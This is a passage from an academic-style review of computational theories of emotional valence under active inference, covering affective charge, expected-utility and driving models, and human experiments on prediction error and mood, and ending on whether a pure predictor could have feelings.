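The dot product multiplies each policy's loss of probability by its expected free energy and adds up the results. The sum is the average expected free energy under the old beliefs minus the average under the new ones. Lower expected free energy is better, so a falling average gives a positive charge.

Suppose a rat in a maze can go left or right:

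| | Expected free energy | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Go right | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average expected free energy | | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The affective charge is 1.6 − 1.2, or +0.4. For the rat's beliefs to move this far, its observations must have been almost four times as probable under the first policy as under the second.

The rat's confidence now rises. The model subtracts the affective charge from β, the inverse of γ. The starting beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 imply a β of about 2.36, and a single update lowers it to 1.96, which raises γ from 0.42 to 0.51. If the scores stayed the same, the rat would start the next round with a belief of about 0.735 in going left instead of 0.7.

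If the observations had favoured going right and moved the beliefs to 0.4 and 0.6, the average would have risen to 2.2, giving an affective charge of −0.6. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new beliefs would be positive in both cases, at about 0.12 and 0.19, so it doesn't distinguish a welcome change of mind from an unwelcome one. Hesp and colleagues present affective charge as a way to give such changes a sign.

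### When there is only one thing to do

An agent with a single policy believes in it with a probability of 1, both before and after any observation. Therefore

AC = (1 − 1) · G = 0

The result is the same however good or bad the policy's score is, and however fast the agent's prediction errors are falling. Precision (γ) makes no difference either, because a softmax over one score always gives 1. The agent might still start with a belief about whether its higher-level state is good or bad, but affective charge would never change that belief.

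An affective charge requires at least two policies with different scores, and an observation that shifts belief between them. If going left and going right both score 2, the average stays at 2 however the beliefs move.

The formula also ignores how good the options are overall. If the rat's scores were 101 and 103, the average would fall from 101.6 to 101.2, and the charge would again be +0.4. So a patient who learns which of two dreadful treatments is better gets the same charge as a traveller choosing between two pleasant hotels, provided that the gap between the scores and the shift in belief are the same. This is partly plausible, since people do feel relieved to know what to do even when the choice is grim. But if the patient then learned that both treatments were worse than she had thought, by the same amount, the news would have no affective charge, even though most people would find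 it upsetting.

### The rat in the maze

Hesp and colleagues tested the model on a standard task in which a simulated rat looks for food in a T-shaped maze. The food is at the end of either the left or the right arm. The rat can go straight to one of these arms or first visit a third, where a cue shows which way the food lies. Checking the cue makes the choice safe but uses up a move. The food was on the left for the first 32 of 64 trials and on the right for the rest, so the rat had to learn one arrangement and then its reverse.

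The rat's valence was negative at first, when the rat did not know where the food usually was, and became positive as the rat learned. It turned negative again after the food moved, and positive once the rat had learned the new arrangement. Hesp and colleagues call the negative phases anxiety and the positive ones confidence. Pattisapu and colleagues describe the rat's behaviour as riskier when valence was positive and more cautious after the food had moved.

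The higher-level state distinguishes this rat from one without valence. Both can adjust their precision during a trial as evidence comes in, but only the rat with valence has a record of how well its action model has been doing lately, which it can use to set its confidence before a trial starts. Hesp and colleagues see setting confidence in advance as the purpose of representing valence. A rat without valence would begin the thirtieth successful trial with the same baseline confidence as the first, even if it had learned where the food was by then.

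The head start can also do harm. On trial 33, the rat with valence begins with confidence it earned under the old arrangement, just when that confidence is least deserved. Hesp and colleagues claim only that the simulation makes the model look plausible, and describe fitting the model to behaviour and brain data as the next step. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* (2024) adds that it is unclear what neural mechanism could carry out the process. Dopamine is one candidate. According to *Born to act* (2025), there is some evidence that short bursts of it track changes in policy precision.

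In an earlier model by some of the same researchers, an agent's affective state could change without new observations. In *Sophisticated Affective Inference*, Hesp, Tschantz and colleagues (2020) gave an agent the ability to search a branching tree of possible futures, including how each outcome would change what it believed later. With certain settings, the agent kept imagining until it reached unlikely but frightening situations, and its affective state changed as a result. Hesp and colleagues compare this to rumination. An account based only on errors in predicting the present input would not predict negative affect here, because the agent had sensed nothing surprising.

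### What is left of falling error

Later researchers often treat affective charge as a version of the older idea. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* explains it as a change in the rate at which prediction error falls. *Born to act* describes it as a score for the "error dynamics" of the agent's model, and *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* lists it among theories that treat valence as a rate.

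Hesp and colleagues keep the idea that valence depends on change and signals how much an agent should trust its model. They also keep Van de Cruys's idea that valence is a form of metacognition, because their agent has beliefs about how reliable its own beliefs are. But where Joffily and Coricelli tied valence to changes in the free energy of what the agent is perceiving, Hesp and colleagues tie it to changes in the free energy that the agent expects from its actions, averaged over the policies it might follow.

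Valence on the 2013 definition and affective charge can differ, and either can be positive when the other isn't. If someone strapped into a roller coaster gradually works out the track, their valence is positive on the 2013 definition, but their affective charge is zero because they have no policies to choose between. Now suppose a hiker is unsure which of two paths leads home, and a church bell from the left startles her. Her free energy jumps, so her valence is negative on the 2013 definition, but she learns from the bell that she should go left, so her affective charge is positive.

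The 2021 model also fits Fernández Velasco and Loev's premise that only predictions are conscious. By their argument, affective charge could not be a content of experience because it is a correction. But the higher-level state that the agent infers from the charge is a belief, so if their premise is right, this state is the better candidate for felt valence. The agent can also go on believing that its state is good while the charge is zero.

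### Being right about a cheat

A recent model puts prediction error back into affective charge. Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, simulated an agent that plays an investment game with four partners. The agent starts each round with 10 units and invests up to 5 of them. If it invests 4 and its partner cooperates, it ends the round with 12, and if the partner defects it ends with 6. It keeps a separate estimate of its confidence for each partner, based on

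charge = α ln(p / 0.5)

where p is the probability that the agent gave to what the partner actually did, and α sets how sensitive the agent is. A coin toss would have given 0.5, so the charge is positive if the agent predicted its partner better than chance.

If α is 1 and the agent is 90 per cent sure that a known cheat will defect, the charge is about +0.59 when he does. If the agent gives an erratic partner a 30 per cent chance of cooperating, the charge is about −0.51 when she cooperates, even though her cooperation makes the agent richer. In the simulations, the agent was more confident in partners who were more predictable. Its confidence had a correlation of −0.66 with surprise and only 0.09 with its earnings. The first correlation is expected, since surprise drives the confidence estimate, but it held while the agent was also choosing its partners and investments.

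Higher confidence made the agent commit more firmly to its policies but did not necessarily increase its earnings. When a reliable partner suddenly turned against it, the agent's old confidence kept affecting its choices for a while, which is the danger the rat faced on trial 33.

This charge no longer requires alternative policies, because even an agent with one policy can predict its partner well or badly. Alternatives matter only afterwards, when the agent uses its confidence to choose. The charge also no longer depends on change. An agent that predicts its partner with 90 per cent confidence gets +0.59 in every round in which it is right, even if its predictions have stopped improving. In this respect, the model resembles Van de Cruys and Wagemans's 2011 view that the size of an error matters, except that errors smaller than a random guess would produce count as good. Shah and Pashea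 say their quantity is not meant to be felt valence.

### Better than expected

Pattisapu and colleagues moved furthest from falling error. They wanted a definition that did not involve choosing between policies and that a psychologist could easily interpret:

valence = utility − expected utility

The utility of an observation is its log probability under the agent's preference prior, ln p(o | C). Expected utility is the average utility that the agent had forecast for this moment.

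Their agent searches a set of connected places for a lost object, such as a wallet. Suppose that seeing the wallet is worth 2.2 units more than not seeing it. If the agent was 95 per cent sure that the wallet was on the desk, finding it brings a valence of only +0.1, but not finding it brings −2.1. If the agent was only 10 per cent sure, finding it brings +2.0 and not finding it brings −0.2.

In the simulations, arousal was the agent's remaining uncertainty, and valence and arousal together determined its emotion on a standard circular chart of emotion words. An agent that correctly remembered where the object was stayed calm. One that remembered wrongly went from calm to angry when it looked in the wrong place, then to relaxed when it found the object. In two further scenarios there was no object to find. An agent that allowed for this possibility went from alert to calm, while one that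 was certain the object was somewhere alternated between anger and depression.

These sequences are believable, but the labels come from the chart, and Pattisapu and colleagues did not compare them with how people feel during a search. The agent's valence also doesn't affect what the agent does. The researchers only read it from the model, so it lacks the function that valence has in Joffily and Coricelli's model and in Hesp and colleagues' model.

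The definition keeps only the comparison with expectation from the earlier theories, and it compares outcomes instead of rates of progress. Under this definition, getting better at predicting is no longer pleasant in itself. If the agent has no preferences, every observation has the same utility and valence is always zero, so the slot-machine agent of 2013 would feel nothing. But the agent doesn't need to have a choice. A passenger on a train with one possible route can be pleased that the train arrives early.

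An agent whose forecasts are accurate will also have an average valence of zero. The agent that was 95 per cent sure gains 0.1 nineteen times out of twenty and loses 2.1 the other time, which cancel out. Only an agent that keeps underestimating how well things will go can feel good on average, whereas on Fernández Velasco and Loev's theory overestimating helps an agent feel good. Pain that someone has forecast exactly would have neutral valence, as an unchanging ache does on Van de Cruys's definition.

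### Anger at the wheel

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, applied the definition to a simulated driver who plans several steps ahead. Pattisapu and colleagues had compared the present observation with its forecast. Schumann and colleagues instead evaluate the whole stretch of road that the driver is planning for. They score how good it looks under the current plan and subtract how good the same stretch looked under the driver's last five plans. Valence therefore measures how the forecast has changed, so a driver who has expected trouble ahead for some time, and still expects it, has neutral valence.

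Plans that the driver considered and rejected are left out on purpose, so that they do not affect the driver's feelings. In Hesp and colleagues' model, these rejected plans make an affective charge possible.

Schumann and colleagues also redefined arousal, as uncertainty about whether there will be a collision. If arousal were uncertainty about where other cars are, a car far down the road would cause more of it than one about to hit the driver, because the positions of distant cars are the most uncertain.

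They ran 128 simulations of each of two scenarios, and in half of them the other driver broke the rules. In one scenario, a car approaches in the opposite lane at 40 miles per hour. If it stays in its lane, the simulated driver becomes more aroused at first and then feels good as the danger passes. If the other car starts to cross the line, the simulated driver's valence drops and arousal climbs, which the chart labels anger. In the example they describe in detail, the simulated driver brakes and swerves about two and a half seconds after the other car starts to cross, and relaxes once a collision has become unlikely.

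In the other scenario, a car ignores a give-way sign. In the runs that ended in a crash, the driver's arousal fell shortly before impact because the collision was no longer in doubt. Valence also began to rise, because the driver had braked and now expected to crash at a lower speed than before. Schumann and colleagues accept that the drop in arousal is unrealistic and attribute it to the model ignoring how badly the driver might be hurt. They defend the rise in valence as consistent with the driver's preferences. It is, but it also shows how much the definition relies on comparison, since few people would start to feel better on realising that they were about to crash at a lower speed.

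Schumann and colleagues raise a related problem. Someone stuck in a traffic jam soon predicts the next few seconds perfectly, so in their model the person's valence returns to zero. But the person may stay annoyed for an hour because they had expected a smooth journey. The paper suggests adding expectations on longer timescales. Carver and Scheier's reference speed would also solve the problem, as long as the driver's standard for a decent journey did not fall along with the forecast. Like the search model, the driving model has not been compared with human data, and the driver's anger does not affect their driving.

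### Errors about oneself

A further group of models keeps prediction error but limits it to errors about oneself. In *Feeling our place in the world* (2024), which deals with self-esteem, valence reflects how accurately people predict what they themselves will do. If they predict their own actions well, they are probably able to act in ways that suit their goals. Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference*, developed this into a formula for two people interacting:

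valence = α × self-error × self-relevance + β × earlier valence

The self-error is the difference between the state that a person expected to be in and the one they are in. Self-relevance is how much the situation matters to their identity. The last term carries over some of the valence from earlier moments, especially from similar situations, and α and β are weights. (This β has nothing to do with the inverse precision of 2021.)

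Suppose a new teacher expects her lesson to rate 7 out of 10, but it rates 4, an error of −3. With α at 1, the lesson contributes −2.4 if teaching is central to how she sees herself (self-relevance 0.8), and −0.3 if she was only filling in for a colleague (self-relevance 0.1). Her earlier valence of −1, multiplied by a β of 0.5, adds −0.5, so her total is −2.9 in the first case and −0.8 in the second.

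The carried-over term allows lasting misery, which the 2013 definition did not. If we take the earlier valence to be that of the previous moment, a contribution of −1 at every step makes valence settle at −2 and stay there as long as the error persists. Valence again depends on how large the error is, whether or not the error is changing.

In the example, the error has a sign because a lesson can go better or worse than expected. The sign is less clear in the paper. Hinrichs and colleagues describe positive valence as a mark of smooth interaction, but one of their formulas uses the absolute size of the self-error. With positive weights, a larger error would make valence more positive, so the formula needs a signed error or a minus sign.

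Choice enters later than it did in 2021. A person's valence is first calculated without any policies, and then makes some policies more likely, favouring those that fit their picture of themselves and the relationship. Hinrichs and colleagues add that this signal can affect policies without reaching awareness, or can be a conscious feeling. They propose to detect moments when two people fall out of sync by recording both brains at once and tracking how the network of connections between the recordings changes shape. They have not yet simulated a pair of such agents.

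## 2008 to 2026: experiments on people, and cases that do not fit

Researchers have run most of the recent models only in simulation. Experiments on people have usually measured the simpler effect of a single error on how someone feels, and much less often the speed at which errors shrink.

"Error" also means two different things in this research. In a perception task, it is the size of the mismatch between what the person predicted and what they perceived, regardless of sign. In a gambling task, it is usually the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected, so a positive error means the person did better than expected. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* (2022) draws this distinction, noting that good feelings go with successful prediction in studies of perception but with positive errors in gambling. A theory that explains all valence by falling error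 can count the gambler's unexpected win as a reduction in error only if it includes a preference prior.

### Arrows, colour words and digits

In the Stroop task, naming the ink color of the word RED printed in blue takes effort because the word suggests another answer. Psychologists call this clash conflict. Schouppe, Braem and colleagues (2015), in *No pain, no gain*, compared how people feel about conflict before and after they have dealt with it. To measure the feeling indirectly, they had participants sort a word such as "flowers" or "murder" as positive or negative after each stimulus. If the stimulus left a slight bad feeling, participants should be relatively quick to sort the negative words.

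In the first experiment, 20 students looked, without responding, at a column of arrows whose middle arrow agreed or disagreed with the rest. Disagreement favoured the negative words, with a partial eta squared of 0.19 (roughly, the share of the variation that the effect accounts for once other effects are set aside). Another 20 students first had to report the middle arrow's direction, and for them disagreement favoured the positive words, with an effect of 0.21. The same reversal appeared in 32 students who named the ink colour of colour words, though the effect was only 0.10.

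Van de Cruys's definition fits this well if conflict raises prediction error and solving it lowers the error. But Schouppe and colleagues prefer the explanation that people expect to do worse on conflict trials, so a correct answer is better than they expected. That would be a reward error, with success as the reward. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, because a conflict trial involves both a bigger fall in prediction error and a lower expectation of success. Schouppe and colleagues also point out that their measure only compares conflict trials with easy ones, so the reversal might come from easy trials favouring the negative words.

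Later results are mixed. In *When conflict influences liking* (2018), people liked neutral stimuli less after conflicting colour words, whether or not they had to respond to the words. *Conflict-Elicited Negative Evaluations of Neutral Stimuli* (2019) notes that responding correctly seemed to remove the bad feeling in one earlier study, but that the studies used different kinds of conflict.

Weis, Kunde and Wirth (2026), in *Playing With Matches*, kept surprise constant. Their 97 participants saw a digit, such as 3, followed by either the same digit or the next one up, and reported whether the pair was a match or a sequence. Both were equally likely, but most participants said they had been looking for matches, and they felt better after correctly reporting a match than after correctly reporting a sequence. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22), and it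 reversed in the minority who had been looking for sequences. When the task was to name the colour of the digits, matches did not leave participants feeling better than sequences did. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants what to look for, and they again felt better when they found it.

What people were looking for therefore mattered more than how likely it was. A search target resembles a preference prior more than a forecast, although people have no deep desire to see two threes. The result also fits poorly with the idea that a bigger fall in error feels better, since participants were faster on matches and presumably had less error to resolve. Schouppe and colleagues found that harder trials were more pleasant, whereas Weis and colleagues found that easier ones were. All these effects are so small that participants may not have felt anything they could name.

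### Happiness during a gamble

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked people directly. They scanned the brains of 26 people who chose 150 times between a certain sum of money and a gamble. Every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. This formula fitted the ratings best:

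happiness = baseline + sum over past trials of γᵏ (w₁ × certain reward + w₂ × expected value + w₃ × reward error)

Here k is how many trials ago something happened, and γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The expected value is the average payout of a gamble, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ differ from person to person.

A gamble that pays £2 or nothing with equal probability has an expected value of £1, so winning is an error of +1 and losing an error of −1. With invented weights of 4 for expected value and 8 for error, a win adds 12 points of happiness (4 + 8) and a loss takes away 4 (4 − 8 = −4). The average γ was 0.61, so 8 per cent of either effect remains five trials later. On average the formula accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings.

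If w₂ and w₃ were equal, the expectation would cancel out and only the reward would count. But w₂ was smaller, so people were less happy with the same reward if they had expected more. Rutledge and colleagues found this again in two further laboratory groups, of 22 and 21 people, and in a phone game with 18,420 players, where it held in all but one of 92 batches of 200. Growing richer did not make people happier overall. The 26 participants went from £20 to £28.51 on average, while their happiness went from 60 to 54 out of 100, a change that could easily be chance.

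Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, repeated the study with a plan registered in advance, and FORRT's replication atlas lists the original result as mostly confirmed. *Negative reward prediction errors shift mood but do not selectively drive frustration*, a 2026 conference poster, describes a more direct intervention, in which a program used ratings from 22 young adults to choose each person's next reward prediction errors, pushing their mood towards a target.

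Surprise alone cannot explain these results. In gambles with two equally likely outcomes, a win and a loss are equally surprising (−ln 0.5, or about 0.69) but have opposite effects on happiness.

The results may still be about rates. Suppose a player wants to reach a certain sum, and treats the gap between that sum and her winnings as an error. Every pound she wins then closes the gap by a pound, and each part of the formula corresponds to a quantity from the theories:

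| In the gambling task | In terms of the gap |
|---|---|
| Reward received | how fast the gap is closing (rate) |
| Expected value | how fast she expects it to close (expected rate) |
| Reward error | the difference between the two (rate against expectation) |

In these terms, Rutledge and colleagues found that happiness depends on the expected rate and, more strongly, on how the actual rate compares with it. Fernández Velasco and Loev's definition includes only the expected rate, and Kiverstein and colleagues' includes only the comparison. In the group of 21, a hopeful gamble raised happiness even when the program never revealed the result, which supports counting the expected rate as a separate factor. But the translation assumes that players think of money as a gap to close. Carver and Scheier would accept that more easily than someone who thinks of prediction error as a mismatch between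 a forecast and an input.

### Winning and learning

People usually also learn something about their chances from a reward error, so it is hard to know whether they respond to the reward or to what they learned. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated the two. Its 75 participants repeatedly chose one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn if it won, a number set at random, but participants had to learn from experience how often each car won. Blain and Rutledge could therefore compare the reward error, in points, with the probability error, which was 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, minus the estimated chance of winning.

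Probability errors explained happiness better. Alone, they accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in ratings when the better car stayed the same and 44 per cent when it changed every 20 races, compared with 38 and 39 per cent for reward errors. Adding the estimated chance of winning raised the figures to 58 and 62 per cent. With the average weights from the stable task, a single race has these effects on happiness, in standard deviations:

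| | Chosen car had an 80% chance | Chosen car had a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| It wins | +0.49 | +0.83 |
| It loses | −0.83 | −0.49 |

The results don't support the suggestion in the paper's title that people enjoy learning. People learn as much from an unexpected loss as from an unexpected win, although the win feels good and the loss feels bad. At the average learning rate in the stable task, 0.16, either one shifts the estimate by about 13 percentage points. Happiness depended on winning, adjusted for how likely the win had been. The adjustment was modest, since a model that only counted wins and losses accounted for 57 and 63 per cent of the variation, about as much as the full model.

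The order of wins and losses tests the 2013 definition. Suppose the player has a preference prior for winning, so that each win has low free energy and each loss high. Valence then compares the latest race with the one before, so a second win in a row is neutral. If a happiness rating is a fading sum of these valences, with a forgetting factor of 0.6, the latest win counts as +1, the win before it as −0.4 and the one before that as −0.24, because each earlier win makes the next one less of an improvement. In the fitted models, however, earlier wins raise present happiness, by about 0.6 and 0.36 times as much as the latest one. To keep the definition, one would have to measure free energy against a goal that spans many races, like the gap in the gambling task, rather than race by race.

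The changing task also closely resembles Joffily and Coricelli's 2013 slot machine, so it bears on their proposal that bad feelings speed up learning. When the better car kept changing, average happiness was lower (49.5 instead of 55.0) and the learning rate was about three times as high (0.47 instead of 0.16), as their rule would suggest. But people whose happiness reacted more strongly to errors did not learn faster. People with more symptoms of depression did not learn at a different rate either, although Joffily and Coricelli expected low mood to keep people unsure of their predictions. However, the volunteers were healthy. Blain and Rutledge also told them which task they were doing, so they could have adjusted their learning without relying on their feelings.

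### Exam grades and the option not taken

William Villano, Aaron Heller and colleagues studied grades, which students care about more than points in a game. They texted students on a psychology course to ask what grade they expected and how they felt, before and after the grades came out. *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (University of Miami, 2020) reports that the gap between the expected and actual grade affected the students' emotions much more than the grade itself did. Bad feelings after an unexpected grade lasted longer than good ones. The study measured a reward error and cannot show whether progress matters, because a single grade has no rate of change.

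*Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations of feelings about outcomes. A feeling might depend on how good an outcome is, on how it compares with what the person expected (the prediction error), or on how it compares with what another choice would have brought. In the first study, 101 people chose between two pictures, each of which could win or lose up to $5, and then saw the result of both. Feelings reflected a mixture of the three, with prediction error accounting for about 0.50 of the effects, the option not taken for 0.24 and reward for 0.18. If feelings had depended purely on prediction error, each extra dollar expected would have lowered them exactly as much as each extra dollar received raised them.

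In the second study, 191 people reported how an outcome had made them feel, instead of how they felt in general. Reward accounted for 0.71 and error for 0.04. The payouts had also changed, to a win or loss of $2, but Parr and colleagues had expected the new question to draw attention to the reward. Error can therefore seem to be the main source of feeling or almost irrelevant, depending on the question.

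People in both studies felt worse if the picture they didn't choose had paid more. This is a problem for Schumann and colleagues' simulated driver, whose feelings don't depend on any of the plans it rejected.

A third study, with 421 people, tested whether feelings guide later choices. Each picture paid at most five cents, but a box on the screen showed a win or loss of $2, and half the time participants received that amount instead. Getting five cents felt worse when the box showed a win than when it showed a loss. People later preferred the pictures that had left them feeling better, even after accounting for what those pictures had paid. This supports Carruthers's claim that valence drives learning.

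Two other studies come closer to measuring progress. In *Dissecting the links between reward and loss, decision-making, and self-reported affect* (2021), feelings followed recent reward errors, while the average rate of earning had no clear effect. That counts against a theory in which speed matters regardless of expectation. The preprint *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* describes an earlier experiment in which people judged stimuli of varying difficulty. They felt better when they expected an easy trial and when the trial was easy, but a trial that was easier than expected gave no extra pleasure, as Kiverstein and colleagues' theory would predict it should. In the preprint's reworked task, however, only the comparison with expectation mattered.

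### What a test of the rate would need

None of these experiments changed how fast prediction error fell while keeping everything else the same. A 50–50 gamble cannot be used to do this, because nobody can learn to predict its outcome.

A direct test would use material that people can learn to predict but gain nothing from, such as the Danish radio programme. The experimenter could make error fall quickly for some listeners and slowly for others, but reach the same level for everyone by the time they rate how they feel. If feeling depends on how fast error falls, the first group should be happier. The experimenter could then announce that the next passage will be easy or difficult, which would change the expected rate without changing past error. Asking listeners in advance how quickly they expect to improve would show whether feeling depends only on the difference between their actual and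 expected rates. Games would also suit such tests because designers can control how difficulty changes. *Mastering uncertainty* (2022) explains the pleasure of video games by error falling faster than players expect.

Giving people advance information is another way to separate knowledge from reward. Blain and Rutledge cite studies that link midbrain dopamine activity to seeking information about a coming reward, even when the information cannot change anything. They suggest using mood ratings to measure how much people value such knowledge in itself. Choices alone would not be enough, because wanting to know something is different from being pleased to find out.

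### The dog behind the fence

A woman walks past the same house every day. One morning a Doberman rushes at the fence, barking, and from then on she watches the fence when she passes, although the dog is hardly ever there. Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues, in *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing* (2020), argue that predictive processing cannot explain this. According to its theory of attention, people attend to the signals they expect to be most precise, and she has little reason to expect precise signals from a yard that is usually empty. She watches the fence because failing to notice the dog could be dangerous.

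They make the same point with a button that pays out only 1 per cent of the time. Expected precision is low, so people's attention should wander, but it won't if the prize is $1,000. Precision doesn't measure how much is at stake in misreading a signal.

Ransom and colleagues conclude that three attempts to fit feeling into predictive processing, including Joffily and Coricelli's, fail on this point. On a quiet morning nothing at the fence makes free energy rise, so under the 2013 definition there is no negative valence there to attract her attention.

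The best reply treats looking as a policy. Suppose her preference prior assigns a probability of 0.001 to being startled, and she predicts a probability of 0.05 if she doesn't look and 0.001 if she does. The risk term of expected free energy is then about 0.15 if she doesn't look and zero if she does, so she looks. If she minded being startled less, and her preference prior assigned it a probability of 0.05, the risk term for not looking would be zero.

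Ransom and colleagues object to treating value as the logarithm of a prior probability, because something can be valuable without being likely. The reply avoids this by keeping a person's preference separate from her forecast, which is why Wilson and colleagues regard such preferences as desires. A measure of valence based on forecasts alone still could not distinguish a rare Doberman from an equally rare squirrel.

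### Pain and grief that stay the same

If valence is the rate at which prediction error changes, a constant error has no valence. Yet chronic pain can hurt as much in its tenth month as in its first, and grief can last for years.

One reply is that the error only looks constant. A widower sets out two plates every evening, then remembers. His error rises and falls each time. On the 2013 definition the rise and fall cancel, so the reply explains his pangs of grief but also implies an equal amount of relief. The reply works only if bad feelings outweigh good ones. There is some evidence that they do, since the students' bad feelings lasted longer and Blain and Rutledge's participants reacted more strongly to losses than to wins.

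Another reply is that patients with back pain feel bad because they expect to improve every week and don't. But then the pain should stop being unpleasant once they give up hope of recovery. Their backs still hurt after that, though giving up hope may spare them disappointment.

The third reply is to let the size of an error count as well as its change, as Van de Cruys and Wagemans did in 2011. The happiness formula already works this way. If someone has a reward error of −1 on every trial and the forgetting factor is 0.61, the effects build up to about −2.6 and stay there while the error persists. Rutledge and colleagues expect people to adapt to lasting changes, which would shrink the error. That seems right for a pay cut. But the body's expectation of being intact is a preference prior, which does not adapt, so in pain the error and the bad feeling would both last. This is probably the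 most convincing reply, but accepting it means giving up the claim that valence is simply a rate.

### Bad news that proves correct

Suppose a patient is 80 per cent sure that she has an incurable disease, and a test confirms it. Her forecast was good, and her uncertainty about the diagnosis, measured as average surprise, falls from 0.50 to zero. If valence depended only on how well she predicts, the result should please her.

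Van de Cruys comes closest to a direct answer. He argues that a harmful event does real damage only when an organism has failed to prepare for it, so confirmed predictions have good biological reasons to feel good. Someone who correctly takes a rattling sound for a snake can step around it, but no preparation will save the patient. He adds that preparing for a harm that never comes is often wasteful, which suggests that a false alarm should feel bad, yet most people whose tests come back clear are overjoyed.

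Preference priors give a better answer. The result confirms her forecast about the disease but violates her expectation of staying alive, and the violation matters far more. Similarly, in the racing-car experiment, people who backed a car with a 20 per cent chance of winning expected it to lose, but the loss still lowered their happiness by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.83 for an unexpected loss.

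Fernández Velasco and Loev could answer that the patient now expects her life to become less predictable, so her expected rate is negative. That may be part of what she feels. But the theory implies that if her doctor could tell her exactly what would happen in each of her remaining months, the news should comfort her, and more precise news should comfort her more.

### Salience and evaluation

In *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*, Jiang and Luo (2025) argue that theories that define valence by properties of prediction error risk confusing emotion with salience or surprise. They also argue that these theories leave out the evaluation that makes an experience good or bad for someone.

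This is a fair complaint against a theory based on the size of errors. Joffily and Coricelli, whom Jiang and Luo cite, can reply that their definition uses the direction of change, so rising and falling free energy have opposite valence even if they are equally salient. But the sign shows only whether prediction is getting better or worse, not whether things are getting better for the patient whose test confirmed her fears.

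Jiang and Luo propose that valence is a judgement about what a situation means for oneself. In their model, the brain interprets the situation and compares its value with the value it expected. It then retrieves the most relevant version of the self from autobiographical memory, along with the valence stored with that memory. A promotion might feel good partly because it brings back a proud day at school. Their formula has the same form as Hinrichs and colleagues' formula for two people interacting, with the retrieved memory supplying the earlier valence.

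They present no data, and their formula has a problem with signs too. They define the error about oneself as a distance in meaning, which has no sign, so doing much better than one's self-image could be the same distance away as doing much worse. Whether the feeling is good or bad then depends on the retrieved memory, which got its valence from an earlier judgement of the same kind. Some first experience must have got its valence in another way, perhaps from the intrinsic value that their model computes from the state of the body before any memory comes in.

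## Whether valence on these accounts needs action, or something at stake

Jiang and Luo object that these accounts lack an evaluation. Other critics think a system with valence must have a choice of actions, or something to lose. Most of the definitions so far include neither condition, and we can work out from each definition what a system needs for its valence to differ from zero.

If valence is the rate at which error falls, a system needs only errors that change. But Joffily and Coricelli also hold that valence serves to regulate learning, and someone could make that function part of the definition. The system would then have to use the change in error to regulate its learning, as their slot-machine agent did when λ was above zero. Under that definition, a program that slowed its learning on a fixed schedule would have no valence, however fast its error fell.

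The two theories that involve expected progress require a forecast but no policies, since the man learning Danish only listens. Kiverstein and colleagues also connect valence with readiness to act, but their comparison doesn't include that readiness. Pattisapu and colleagues' account requires a preference but no choice. Only Hesp and colleagues' formula requires a choice between policies, because affective charge is always zero for an agent with a single policy.

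Two papers from 2026 add conditions about what matters to the system. David Balduzzi's *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* restricts valence to systems that would run down if they did nothing to prevent it. Berg's *Why Learning Requires Feeling* restricts it to systems that learn by comparing outcomes with a goal.

| What valence is | What the system must have | Choice of policies? | Something at stake? | Can a pure predictor have it? |
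|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate (Joffily and Coricelli; Van de Cruys's definition) | errors that change | no | no | yes, whenever its error changes |
| Rate that regulates learning (Joffily and Coricelli's function for valence) | learning that uses the change in error | no | no | only if it learns in this way |
| Rate against expectation (Kiverstein and colleagues) | a forecast of its progress, and the result | not for the comparison itself | no | only if it forecasts its own progress |
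| Expected rate (Fernández Velasco and Loev) | a forecast of its progress | no | no | only if it forecasts its own progress |
| Outcome against forecast (Pattisapu and colleagues) | a preference prior and a forecast | no | a preference is enough | no |
| Confidence in action (Hesp and colleagues) | at least two policies with different scores | yes | no | no |
| Motion towards or away from its own end (Balduzzi) | internal signals of something it helps to maintain | no, but its actions must help to sustain it | yes | no, unless its outputs help to sustain it |
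| Error relative to a goal (Berg) | a goal, and learning from the error | no, any output counts as an action | a goal is enough | yes, while it learns |

Most of these theories leave open whether the valence would be felt. Balduzzi adds the condition that the system must be a single subject of experience. Berg needs no such condition because he identifies this kind of error with conscious experience.

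### Whether feelings have to motivate

Hesp and colleagues' formula requires policies, but that is no reason to accept the requirement. The obvious argument for it starts from what feelings do:

1. Feelings motivate. Good ones incline a creature to approach or continue, and bad ones to avoid or stop.
2. To motivate is to make some policies more likely than others.
3. A pure predictor has no policies.

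Therefore, a pure predictor has no feelings.

Fernández Velasco and Loev agree that feelings generally motivate behaviour, but they warn against tying the two too closely. Guilt can feel as bad as fear but is less closely tied to any particular behaviour. Heavy smokers often badly want cigarettes they find unpleasant to smoke.

To refute the first premise, one would need a feeling that motivates nothing. The smoker shows that a strong motive doesn't need a good feeling, much like the rats that stopped searching for sugar water but still drank it. Guilt is a more relevant case, but guilty people tend to apologise or to avoid the person they have wronged. Fernández Velasco and Loev suggest pleasant relaxation as a feeling that doesn't seem to call for any action, but someone relaxing in a warm bath will resist getting out. Fernández Velasco and Loev also allow that a feeling may only make some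 later action more likely, such as looking for more work by an artist one has enjoyed.

The first premise therefore seems true of people. But all the examples come from creatures that can act, so we can't tell from them whether motivating action is part of what a feeling is, or only something feelings do in creatures with choices to make.

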